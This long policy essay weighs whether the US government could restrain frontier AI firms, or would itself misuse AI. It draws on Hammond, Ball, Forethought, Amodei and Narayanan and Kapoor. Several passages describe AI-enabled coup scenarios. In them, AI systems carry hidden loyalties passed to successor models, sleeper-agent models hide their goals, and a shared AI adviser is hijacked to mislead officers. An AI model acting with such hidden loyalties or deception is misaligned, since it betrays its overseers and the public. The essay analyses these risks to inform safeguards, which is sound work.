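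In the third essay he follows this to its end, on the assumption that the US government changes little or not at all. Slow governments either break up or shrink to a few core tasks, and private bodies take over the rest, including protection against the misuse of AI. He calls this techno-feudalism. His model is the airport, where people accept searches and face scanners as the price of entry. Hammond's timeline runs roughly as follows:

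- **2024 to 2027:** Most content on the internet becomes synthetic, and companies begin to automate routine office work.
- **2028 to 2031:** AI matches people at most tasks, and jobs based on knowledge start to disappear. Washington regulates the leading AI firms, but its wider reforms are too timid.
- **2032 to 2035:** Agencies can't keep track of the economy, tax revenue falls, and AI-assisted lawsuits swamp the courts. Commercial disputes move to private arbitrators.
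- **2036 to 2039:** Factories mass-produce general-purpose robots. Neighbourhoods buy their own drones and surveillance, and the federal government becomes little more than a bundle of contracts with private suppliers.
- **2040 onwards:** Cities turn themselves into company towns, and the US armed forces deal mostly with threats inside the country. Engineers in a private city prepare to switch on a superintelligence, and there is nobody left to stop them.

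In this story, countries with ministerial governments and high public trust reform their civil services in the early 2030s. In the United States, vetoes stall the same reforms between agencies, in the courts, in the Senate and in disputes with public-sector unions.

Hammond calls the timeline informed speculation, and his best evidence for it is modest. He points to ride-hailing apps, which cut the share of New York trips made by taxi from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years and moved the market from a public commission's rules to those of private platforms. That shows how quickly customers can abandon a regulated service. But the city kept its authority over the platforms, and in 2018 it limited the number of new ride-hailing vehicles. Although it acted late, it could still enforce the limit because Uber had no means of defying the police.

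The forecast also describes many private bodies each taking over a piece of government, which is different from one firm defeating it. The first could make the second easier, because a government that had already handed its computing, policing and expertise to contractors would have less capacity of its own to use against any of them.

### The narrow corridor

Hammond's argument rests on Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of the narrow corridor, in which liberty survives only while the state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. A strong state need not be centralised. Hammond compares Switzerland with Afghanistan, both mountainous countries with strong local loyalties. Swiss cantons have a great deal of autonomy within a working legal order, whereas the weakness of the Afghan state let the Taliban offer an order of its own.

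Bullock and colleagues give several reasons why the corridor is narrow. Officials and private groups keep trying to extend their power. The right balance differs from one society to another, so countries can't simply copy each other's institutions. New technology can also shift the balance without anyone intending it. Industrialisation, for example, made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress, and democracies adapted through social insurance and collective bargaining. That adaptation wasn't guaranteed, and democracies may not adapt to AI.

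A society could leave the corridor on the despotic side if officials used AI to watch everyone and enforce every rule. Many laws are tolerable only because the police don't always enforce them. Drivers often roll through a stop sign at an empty junction, and Tesla's self-driving software learned the habit from them. Once software was doing it, regulators could see every case, and in 2022 they had Tesla recall the feature. It would be oppressive to enforce laws that completely against people.

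A society would instead end up with an absent Leviathan, a state too weak to govern, if individuals, companies and other private groups gained from AI faster than the government did. People could use AI to build financial structures or false identities that investigators can't untangle. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could also produce more activity than officials could follow, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

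A slow state is also more likely to become despotic. Hammond expects that when governments realise AI threatens their sovereignty, they will be tempted to "clamp down in a totalitarian fashion". A government that had kept up could use milder measures. If a single firm took the power the state had lost, its customers and neighbours would live under a private despot. The corridor argument doesn't show which of these outcomes is more likely. Bullock and colleagues think that either is possible and that governments can avoid both if they adopt AI themselves with enough openness and human oversight.

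### Why military automation is the hardest case

Being slow would harm a government most in dealing with automated military power, because it could not correct its mistake once an automated army was built, while it could still correct a mistake about office work later. Four things make early action difficult.

To stop a firm from building an autonomous military force, a government would have to act while the firm still looked ordinary. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on the balance of power between citizens and their rulers, notes that such a force would still need supply chains, maintenance, infrastructure and organisation. These give a government signs to look for and places to intervene. But a company that makes delivery robots has similar needs, and the longer a government waits for the military purpose to become clear, the less time it has to act.

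A government that acted would also face opposition from people who knew they were being harmed. Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, argued that a policy's chances depend on who gains, who loses and by how much. An order to halt a leading AI firm would hurt its investors, staff and customers at once, while the benefit, a disaster that didn't happen, would be spread across the whole population. Zeckhauser looked at ways in which environmental laws had softened this kind of opposition, including phasing them in and attaching them to other legislation. Both methods are sensible for pollution, but phasing in an order against a firm that is racing to finish an army would give the firm more time to finish it.

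The firm would probably also be useful to the government. Its models might run hospitals or plan military operations, and the generals who understood the danger best might also be the customers who depended on it most. In Tsebelis's terms, this usefulness would move some veto players towards leaving the firm alone. A single veto player can block an order even if all the others support it.

Finally, officials would be acting on a forecast, and the firm could say truthfully that its machines had harmed nobody. Fear brings the veto players together, and before an attack there would be less of it. The government would be in the calm half of the ten-consent example, where the chance of unanimous agreement was below 1 percent. After an attack, agreement might come easily but achieve much less. LawAI, a group that studies law and artificial intelligence, suggests quickly building the institutions,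 information channels and legal authorities that a government might need, while avoiding heavy regulation in the meantime. That would make it easier to act on an uncertain warning, but legislators would still have to create powers before most voters saw a reason for them.

### Executives who act without a vote

The main objection to this view is that it describes legislatures. Vetoes constrain lawmaking more than they constrain presidents, who can issue an order in an afternoon. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 without needing ten approvals. Even Dean Ball, a policy writer who thinks American lawmaking has decayed, worries about what the executive does when laws aren't passed.

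Tsebelis's theory supports the objection. He argues that where veto players can't agree on laws, judges and bureaucrats become more independent, because the legislature finds it hard to overrule them. They may "step into the political vacuum and legislate themselves", he writes in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*. A president gains independence in the same way, because once an order is in force, Congress can undo it only if its own veto players agree and it has either the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses. A political system that is slow to pass laws may therefore be quick to act through its executive. Tsebelis warns that, in the worst case, a presidential system that can't solve its problems may give way to a military regime.

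People who expect the state to fall behind reply that hurried executive action is often badly aimed, short-lived or reversed. The order of June 2026 targeted foreign nationals but cut off every customer, and President Yoon's martial law lasted six hours. Even an order that took months to prepare can be revoked quickly when the presidency changes hands. President Trump revoked President Biden's wide-ranging October 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025.

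The response to the attacks of September 2001 supports only part of this reply. Congress took part, passing the Patriot Act within seven weeks. Hammond thinks the United States overreacted, since terrorism killed far fewer people than everyday dangers did. Haste produced security measures that were poorly matched to the danger and very hard to remove. They have lasted for more than two decades, and officials have extended some of them to domestic threats.

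How much the reply matters depends on what the government has to do. An order that cuts off a data centre's electricity for a month could be enough if it gives inspectors time to find and dismantle a factory, even if the order is badly drafted and a court overturns it in the second month. But keeping a firm from building an army over five or ten years takes paid inspectors, technical staff who stay in their jobs and rules that survive an election, and a president can't provide most of those for long without Congress.

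## The view that the government's own grip is the greater danger

A president who can shut off a firm's models in an afternoon can also decide what those models do next. People who hold this view worry that the state might well win a confrontation with an AI firm. Whoever ran the government would then command systems that could watch every citizen and, in time, replace soldiers. In Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI becomes "the bad guy itself", not what the companies might do. He gave the Vietnam War as the least controversial example of what the United States can do when too little restrains it. Most others who hold the view worry more about what a government might do at home.

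The vetoes that make a government slow to stop a firm also make it slow to turn on its own citizens. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through ten officers, and each is 80 percent likely to obey whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is about 11 percent. If machines that always obey replace seven of the officers, the chance rises to 51 percent. If they replace all ten, the order is certain to go through. This is only an illustration, because real officers watch one another and a plotter may not need all of them.

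*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, adds that the friction of a large bureaucracy has always limited how far leaders could impose their will. The other checks on a government's use of AI are weak. Military and intelligence work is often secret, and legislatures often lack the access and expertise to follow it. Companies can't do much policing either, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any record of how officials use their models.

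### Laws that nobody passes

Dean Ball was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. After leaving government, he made the political case for this view in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, a March 2026 essay about the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. In 2024, under President Biden, the department had agreed not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that find, track and kill people with no human involved. The Trump administration reviewed those terms in July 2025, accepted them and expanded the contract, but later demanded the right to "all lawful use".

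Anthropic would not give up the two restrictions. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, threatened to cut the firm off from every military contractor. On 4 March the department formally notified Anthropic of the narrower supply-chain finding, a step that Rosen (2026) calls unprecedented against an American company.

Ball partly agrees with the department. A manufacturer may say it hasn't certified a fighter jet above a certain altitude, but it would be strange for it to forbid the air force to fly higher, and he thinks Anthropic's terms felt more like such a ban. In his view, the sensible response would have been to cancel the contract and write a procurement rule against such terms. He calls what Hegseth announced an attempt at "corporate murder", and thinks the message to every investor was "do business on our terms, or we will end your business".

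His explanation starts with the slowness of Congress. Anyone who wants to keep the military from using AI for surveillance ought to get a law passed, but that may take fifteen years, so people who care about the result use whatever other tools they have. Anthropic used a contract, and the department used a power meant for suppliers under the control of foreign adversaries. Such tools rarely suit the purpose. The president has more of them than anyone else and can count on only one term, so he has a strong reason to push his goals through quickly. As a result, policy becomes informal, hurried and hard to predict.

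Ball concludes that democratic control of AI differs from government control, and that the gap between them is wider than it has ever been. He doesn't blame just one party. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), he said the left would probably do much the same in a "more gentlemanly, technocratic fashion".

One contract dispute can't establish Ball's larger claim that the American republic is dying, and he admits that he doesn't know how far the process has gone. The dispute is better evidence that when a firm refuses the executive's terms, officials may resort to a severe penalty that lawmakers designed for something else. By June 2026 the government was also deciding which companies could use frontier models. Willison (2026) quoted Ball's complaint that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve whatever hundred companies the government allows.

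An "all lawful use" condition protects people only as well as the law does. Many weather apps, for example, sell their users' locations. Ball told the Hoover Institution that in many areas of national security law it doesn't count as surveillance if an agency buys such data and combines it with other records. Most people used to escape scrutiny because analysts had time to study only important targets, but with AI an agency has, in effect, tens of millions of analysts. Ball also thinks the administration's position is that it decides what is lawful until somebody stops it, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argues that no reasonable person expects this department to follow the law carefully.

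### Three ways to do without supporters

A government could break the law in this way and still leave office after losing an election. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about leaders who would use AI to seize or keep power illegally. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to do the same. An AI-enabled coup would not need those soldiers, and the report identifies three things that could make one possible: AI workforces loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to decisive capabilities.

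The simplest route to a coup is through machines that are openly loyal to one leader. Suppose tension with a rival power is rising and the generals want robot soldiers quickly. The president, as commander-in-chief, insists that the machines obey him, and lawyers insist that they also obey the law, but in the rush nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Later the president orders the machines to surround the legislature and gives them a legal justification that an AI system has written to persuade them. Some of them obey. He doesn't need them all, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the rest from intervening. A general could gain similar control by arguing that one officer should command the machines because extra approvals would slow them down in battle.

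On this view, nobody has to plan a coup at the start. Leaders want obedient subordinates for ordinary reasons, and existing military AI leaves questions of legality to its human operators. A president could similarly replace civil servants with systems that put his directives first, then enforce the law selectively against his opponents. Forethought worries most about automation in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

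An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the army or the public but secretly serves one person. A president who wanted such a system would need technical help. He might put an ally in charge of a national AI project, and the ally would have the project's AI systems train the next generation to favour the president. That generation would do the same to its successors, and eventually the armed forces would be buying weapons that the compromised systems had designed. A general could try the same thing through a contractor. Inspectors would test the weapons before the armed forces bought them, but if one project was far ahead of all the others, only its own AI might be good enough to do the testing.

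The ally could make the systems loyal to himself rather than to the president. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the director of a US government project does this and has combat robots surround the White House. A state that gathers AI into one project to protect itself from companies may therefore create a rival among its own officials. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to detect, and training it took a lot of skilled work. The danger depends on AI taking over that work and on detection falling behind.

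Exclusive access gives a few people capabilities nobody else has. A president might centralise AI development on security grounds and restrict its best hacking tools to a handful of officials, including himself. If the legislature opposed him, he could use the tools to break into the army's automated weapons, disable some and impose martial law with the rest. Generals could also stage a coup without automated weapons. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, a few plotters with advanced hacking tools could take it over and use it to tell all those officers at once that the coup had already succeeded. Coups often work because they look inevitable, so most officers might not resist.

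This kind of access could easily arise from good intentions, because there are sound reasons to keep a dangerous model from the public. US officials can already have a month of early access to new models. That may not matter much now, but it would matter more if AI began to improve itself quickly.

These are all scenarios, and Forethought calls the risk alarmingly high without putting a number on it. They require AI well beyond what existed when the report came out in April 2025, and some also require armies to have automated much of their fighting. Hacking is the one capability on the list that clearly exists already. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI models are tools of national strategic consequence that could disrupt finance and critical infrastructure.

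### Taking power and keeping it

The same essay warns of a "surprise seizure of power". Amodei reasons that intelligence brings enormous power and AI is improving very fast, so somebody could gain such power suddenly or in secret, before the usual democratic checks took effect. His examples are a drone army that obeys unlawful orders and an AI system that infers the most private details of everyone's life from information already available.

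Amodei wants the law to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and he wants a court or legal panel to be able to switch them off. He also thinks that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. He runs a company that has fought the government over two of these subjects, so he has an interest in the outcome. But he also says that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or firms.

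A government would still have to hold the country after seizing it. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, sets out the familiar theory that democracy spread because firearms made large numbers of willing soldiers more valuable than a few armoured horsemen. Drones and robots could reverse that. A reader objected that pikes, longbows and gunpowder had ended cavalry's dominance by about 1500, but that no wave of democracies followed. Another argued that robots can't persuade people that a government is legitimate, and that a hostile population could keep the government from using the country's mines and factories for years.

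The exchange that followed focused on how brutal the ruler was prepared to be. If robots could dig the ore and build more robots, a ruler willing to kill or expel the inhabitants would not need their cooperation. Mass resistance therefore remains a check as long as the economy needs people. It would be weakest where AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes.

### Whether the state should own the firms

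In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the government should own half of the large AI companies. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposed both this and the ownership stakes Trump's officials were considering. He thinks public ownership would replace competition with a contest for official favour. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter chose to fix the board, concluded that it was so protective of the airlines that the only remedy was to abolish it.

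Thierer worries more about speech, because each stake gives officials another way to pressure a firm over what its model tells users. The Trump administration has taken stakes or golden shares in about a dozen companies within a year, and it used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. This is good evidence that politicians will use a stake for political ends, though saving a steel plant is very different from censorship. Another of his examples slightly weakens his case, because Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, needed no shares to threaten broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. Keeping AI firms in private hands would remove only one means of pressure. The alternatives that Thierer prefers, such as broad taxes and general regulation, also depend on a state strong enough to enforce them against the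 firms.

A government that seized a firm might also lose the people who make its models valuable. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard points to Meta, which hired leading researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still hasn't regained a place among the top American firms. Many of these researchers care about more than money. OpenAI attracted them as a non-profit, and Anthropic began when senior staff left OpenAI over safety. They might well resign if soldiers or political appointees took over. But the risk of resignations protects a firm less as AI does more of the research. Once a firm's systems could develop their own successors, a government might need only the systems and a few people willing to run them.

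Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes that if investors give up on the two companies, the government should run them as agencies that produce AI as a public good. A failing firm would have little power to resist a takeover, and its staff would have fewer reasons to stay loyal. But the agencies would answer to the same executive branch that Ball distrusts.

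### Nobody elected the firms either

Limits on what the state may do with AI also protect the companies that make it, and voters can't remove a chief executive. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, made this objection in a post that Thompson quoted on Stratechery: "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" Luckey thinks that even a reasonable-sounding restriction gives the company real power. If a contract allowed autonomous weapons only for defence, someone would have to decide whether an aircraft carrier off a hostile coast was there to defend. He would rather trust an imperfect republic whose voters can dismiss the people who make such decisions.

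Thompson agrees with him, although his own argument rests on force. He is also uneasy about AI surveillance and wants new laws and stronger oversight to address it. He thinks cheering on an unelected executive leads to something even more despotic. Gruber read Thompson's argument as a case against rule by corporations, and noted that the journalist Nilay Patel had read the same passage as a case for fascism.

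The investor Marc Andreessen joked that everyone who used to favour government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, replied that he had called for more oversight for years and saw no contradiction in opposing an attempt to destroy a company. The distinction is fair, because firms can know in advance what a general rule requires of them, but when one firm is punished for refusing a contract, the others learn only that refusing is dangerous. Luckey's appeal to elected leaders is also incomplete because, as Birchtree points out, Congress had passed no law on the military use of AI for Anthropic to defer to.

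Ball told the Hoover Institution that there is some truth in the democratic objection that Anthropic was using private power to set public policy. If the two restrictions mattered so much, he said, the firm should have refused in 2024 to sell the military anything until Congress had written them into law. But he thinks the government could have defended its principle without trying to wreck the company. He also denies that elections are enough, because a country that swings between two all-powerful executives is, in his view, not much of a republic, even if its elections are real. He regards the courts as the last working check, but a fragile one, because the executive has to enforce their judgments.

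Ball also considers state power more dangerous than corporate power, because private corporations "don't have the monopoly on legitimate violence". A company may charge too much or refuse to sell, but it can't put people in prison. This is the best reason to fear the state more, but it holds only while companies have no force of their own. The same reasoning would count against a firm that could build an army. Luckey's objection is strong when elected officials are acting under laws that a legislature wrote, and weaker when one official is deciding alone what the law allows.

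### Where the remedies conflict

People who expect the state to fall behind and people who fear its control give much the same account of Congress. In both accounts, Congress passes few laws, the executive improvises, and a late scare leads to harsh measures.

Some reforms would therefore help with both dangers. Forethought wants the government to log everything it does with AI, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor) to inspect military systems, and whistleblowers in secret programmes to be free to speak to Congress. It suggests adding such rules to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass. A legislature with the expertise to check a president's use of AI would also be better able to tell when a firm was becoming dangerous.

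Other remedies help with one danger and make the other worse. A standing power to shut down a firm would save the months a new law would take, but it would also let a president threaten any company that refused to help with something illegal. Gathering all frontier AI into one government project would remove the private rivals, and Forethought accepts that it could improve security and reduce the pressure to race. But it would also leave the army with a single supplier. Any hidden flaws or loyalties in that supplier's AI would be in every weapon, and there would be no equally capable outsider to look for them. Forethought would rather avoid a single project unless other risks make it necessary.

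A ban on autonomous weapons at home raises the conflict most directly. It would protect citizens from a president's drones, but if a firm built a robot army on American soil, a complete ban would leave human soldiers to face it. Forethought tentatively suggests an exception that would allow autonomous weapons inside the country against foreign invaders or hostile AI systems, and leave any human uprising to human troops. That seems sensible, but someone would have to decide whether a firm's machines counted as hostile, and a president who wanted to use the weapons would have a reason to say they did. Forethought also proposes requiring several people to approve orders to large automated forces, perhaps with a court able to veto them. That would make a coup harder, but it would also give a firm that is about to strike a little more time.

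Whether a government can wait for such approvals depends on how soon a firm would escape its control. In the earlier hypothetical case, an official with a standing power needed ten months to notice the danger, decide and shut the plants, and the firm would escape after eighteen. If a court and a committee of Congress also had to agree, and took three months to do so, the government would shut the plants after thirteen months, still five months before the firm escaped. If the firm would escape after twelve months, the same two approvals would make the government a month too late.

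## The view that competition and slow adoption leave governments enough time

A month's delay in a government's response matters much less if a firm needs decades to become powerful. People who expect no showdown between governments and AI firms think AI will spread through the economy at about the pace of earlier technologies, and that competitors will keep any one firm from getting far ahead. A government would then have years to notice problems and correct its own mistakes, and might never have to stop a company in a hurry.

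### Why a better model doesn't change the economy at once

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough. A normal technology can still be important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

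Their argument separates three processes that run at different speeds. Invention improves the methods, as large language models did. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption happens when people and organisations decide to use the products and change how they work. A new model may appear within months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to connect it to patient records, satisfy regulators and teach it what doctors know but have never written down. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said such barriers would fall gradually over a couple of decades, even if models stopped improving.

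A firm that gained power by selling AI would have to get past these barriers in one industry after another, and institutions outside the firm would largely determine how fast it could do so. If the firm in the earlier hypothetical had needed twenty years to make itself indispensable, a government that took twenty-one months to respond would have had more than eighteen years to spare. This conclusion follows naturally from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument but extends it, since they write mainly about jobs, accidents and misuse.

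### What has held up

The economy has so far behaved much as they expected. In May 2026 they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Thompson doubted their views on safety but accepted their account of the economy. Growth was average, unemployment was below five percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate.

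Software engineering is a harder test of this view, because engineers adopted AI agents very quickly. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, and then testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. Even if AI reduced the coding time to nothing, the rest would take as long as before, so the whole job would go only one and a half times as fast.

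Unreliable agents slow adoption too. A company can safely hand over tasks if an agent always succeeds at the same 70 percent of them, but if the agent may fail at any task three times in ten, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading firms had released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

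None of this proves that change will stay slow. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology may be unlike earlier ones even if its effects arrive gradually at first. Both sides would expect adoption to be slow early on.

### Where 2026 overtook the argument

Narayanan's account of what AI can't do has held up less well. In July 2026 he said language models seemed nowhere close to the flashes of insight behind great scientific discoveries. By the end of November, as Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* noted, Anthropic had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. Part of his explanation still holds, because he also said AI does best where someone can check the answer, and mathematicians can check a proof. But he had allowed for exceptions only in narrow areas, and the Riemann hypothesis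 was among the most famous open problems in mathematics.

AI is also doing more of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how its staff wrote all their code themselves in the early years, later copied short pieces from chatbots, and then had agents that could write whole files. In September 2026 Dario Amodei warned that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, according to The Indian Express' *For AI governance, hard laws over hollow words*.

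Kapoor co-led a test of how far this could go, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Agents took on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the original researchers graded the agents' papers and rejected both. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that they were "nowhere close to the mark" for a leading conference. But two papers are a small sample, and the test used Claude Opus 4.8; Anthropic has since released much stronger models. AI could also greatly speed up research by running experiments for people who still choose the questions.

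Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't think it would transform the economy by itself. A firm might claim to have achieved it after automating a search for small improvements, which is very different from replacing the hundreds of thousands of researchers who contribute ideas to AI. Physical constraints would slow even a brilliant system. New medicines need clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years, and a robot army would need factories.

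This reply is strongest against the idea that everyone will suddenly lose their job. It is weaker against the worry that a firm will use AI for its own purposes, because the firm doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor concede a similar point about criminals, who can do harm with AI without slow organisational change. A firm that used its models to break into networks or design weapons could also avoid that delay, because its managers could decide quickly and its engineers already know how to use the models.

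### Why no firm stays far ahead

Competition could restrain such a firm even if slow adoption didn't. Narayanan and Kapur (*Up the Stack*, 2026) point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier with models that perform similarly. Customers can switch easily because routing software can send the same request to any provider.

Competition between AI firms would probably push prices down to cost, a result economists call the Bertrand paradox. Suppose two firms sell the same product for $10 and each can make it for $6. Either could win every customer by charging $9.90, so the other charges $9.80, and the price keeps falling until it reaches $6 and neither makes a profit. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that firms that had to recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment in five years would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year at a 5 percent margin. The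 higher figure is about a quarter of the world's output. A firm with such thin profits would struggle to pay for a private army out of its earnings, and a government it threatened to cut off could buy from a competitor.

Narayanan and Kapur don't expect customers to stay so free to switch AI suppliers. To escape price competition, AI firms are moving into products that store a customer's documents, run its workflows and are used alongside its staff, who may forget how to do their jobs without them. An AI "digital worker" that knew every team's business could become impossible to remove. Narayanan and Kapur want rules in place before this happens to make switching easy.

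Open-weight models make it even harder for one firm to keep a capability to itself. Their developers, many of them Chinese, publish the weights so that others can run them on their own machines. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports the engineer Sebastian Raschka's measurements of how far these models trail proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on the index he used. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out.

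Other measures give longer gaps. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All these comparisons leave out whatever the leading firms haven't released.

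Few people could run the best open-weight models at home. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and that one recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. A government could afford that, and if its main supplier cut it off, it could switch to a model three to ten months behind the frontier, provided it had prepared the computers and trained its staff.

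### When a few months are enough

The value of a few months' lead depends on how much progress happens in that time. When Kimi K3 came out, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *On Kimi K3* that it was fewer months behind the frontier than earlier open models had been, but added that "the months are denser now".

According to figures from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reported by Tom's Hardware, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, and open models trail them by about 4.4 months. Task length is measured by how long a human would take, and models must succeed on half their attempts. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If the doubling time fell to one month and the delay stayed the same, those tasks would be about 21 times as long as the ones open models can handle.

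The delay might shrink, since followers can use AI in their research too. But the leader could keep its newest models for itself, leaving its rivals to speed up their research with weaker ones. Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimates that they are improving faster than closed ones. If that continued, open models would catch up.

A lead is dangerous only if the firm can make it permanent before anyone catches up. A four-month lead would be little use to a firm that needed two years to build an army, because its rivals would have equally good models long before the army was ready. The same lead might be enough for a firm that could disable its rivals' data centres, and the government's, in a week. Narayanan and Kapur consider it highly implausible that one firm will pull ahead so suddenly. They add that many policymakers and investors can't count on such a jump and must plan for a world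 without one. Governments also have to plan for a sudden jump, since they may get no second chance if it happens.

### Several private powers

If competition works, a government will face several strong companies instead of one. Rivals may report each other's misconduct, and the government can turn to one firm for help against another. A firm that attacked the state might also have to defeat its competitors.

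But officials would have more companies to watch. If each of five firms independently had a 5 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escaped would be about 23 percent. Competition also gives every firm a reason to resist restraint. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. In the Indian Express column, a former Indian technology minister doubted that a voluntary slowdown could survive pressure from competition, investment and China, and cited the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who noted that a slowdown would protect the market leader. A firm can therefore argue, often truthfully, that a limit on it alone would only help its rivals.

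With open-weight models, there may be no company for a government to command. In June 2026 American officials got Anthropic to switch off two models in a day, but they couldn't have recalled a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* (2026) that the spread of powerful AI to ordinary devices erodes the state's monopoly on violence. There are early signs of the danger. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates.

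Competition limits governments as well as firms. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* (2026) says that Washington's unpredictable rules on access to American models were encouraging customers to adopt Chinese ones. Each time the government uses its power over an American firm, some of that firm's business may move to companies the government can't control.

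Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should prepare society to withstand attacks instead of trying to restrict AI to a few actors. They argue that restrictions would gain a few months at most and would have to become steadily harsher. They would rather screen orders for synthetic DNA and help hospitals and power grid operators find their own security flaws. These measures would help against many kinds of attacker but wouldn't stop a firm from building an army.

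It also requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to work together. In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor blame "decades of accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism" for weakening the American state's ability to do such things. Slow adoption may give a government twenty years, but the government still has to pass the laws and hire the people. Narayanan and Kapoor had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people who consider AI far more dangerous than they do also support.

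## Whether a firm could turn automation into an army, and how fast

A robot army would need factories, and the four views differ first on how soon a firm could build enough of them. People who expect no showdown think it would take decades, while those who expect the state to be outpaced think a firm with good enough AI might need only a few years, or even months. The other two views also depend on the answer, because a government could seize or misuse such an army only if someone could build it.

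### From research to robots

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Carl Shulman told Dwarkesh Patel how AI could move from automated thinking to physical machinery. AI would first improve its own software, because a better program can run immediately on every chip a firm already has, while a better chip design helps only after factories have made the chips. AI would then learn to operate the cars, industrial arms and other machines that computers can already control.

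There aren't many such machines, so Shulman expects people to do the physical work at first. An AI system could watch through a phone's camera and talk an untrained worker through a skilled job. Even in an advanced factory, he argues, workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do, and AI could take over that part. The workers would build the first large batches of robots, and those robots would build more robots and factories.

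The car industry, which makes over 60 million vehicles a year, would be the obvious place to start. Shulman's figure for a fully converted industry is a billion robots a year, which would match the industry's current output by mass if a car weighs about a tonne and a half and a robot weighs 90 kilograms. He points out that American factories switched to military production within several years in the Second World War, without AI. But the government ordered and paid for that conversion, whereas a firm would have to buy the factories or persuade their owners to convert them.

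Shulman thinks the robots could be doing more physical work than all humans in less than a year, and that their number could then double every few months. His reasoning is weakest on cost. A company today spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years. An industry that doubles in one year has to recover most of that cost in the first year, which makes the factory's share of each robot's cost about ten times as large. Shulman expects savings from mass production, better designs and no longer paying wages to offset this increase. They might, but nobody has run an industry this way.

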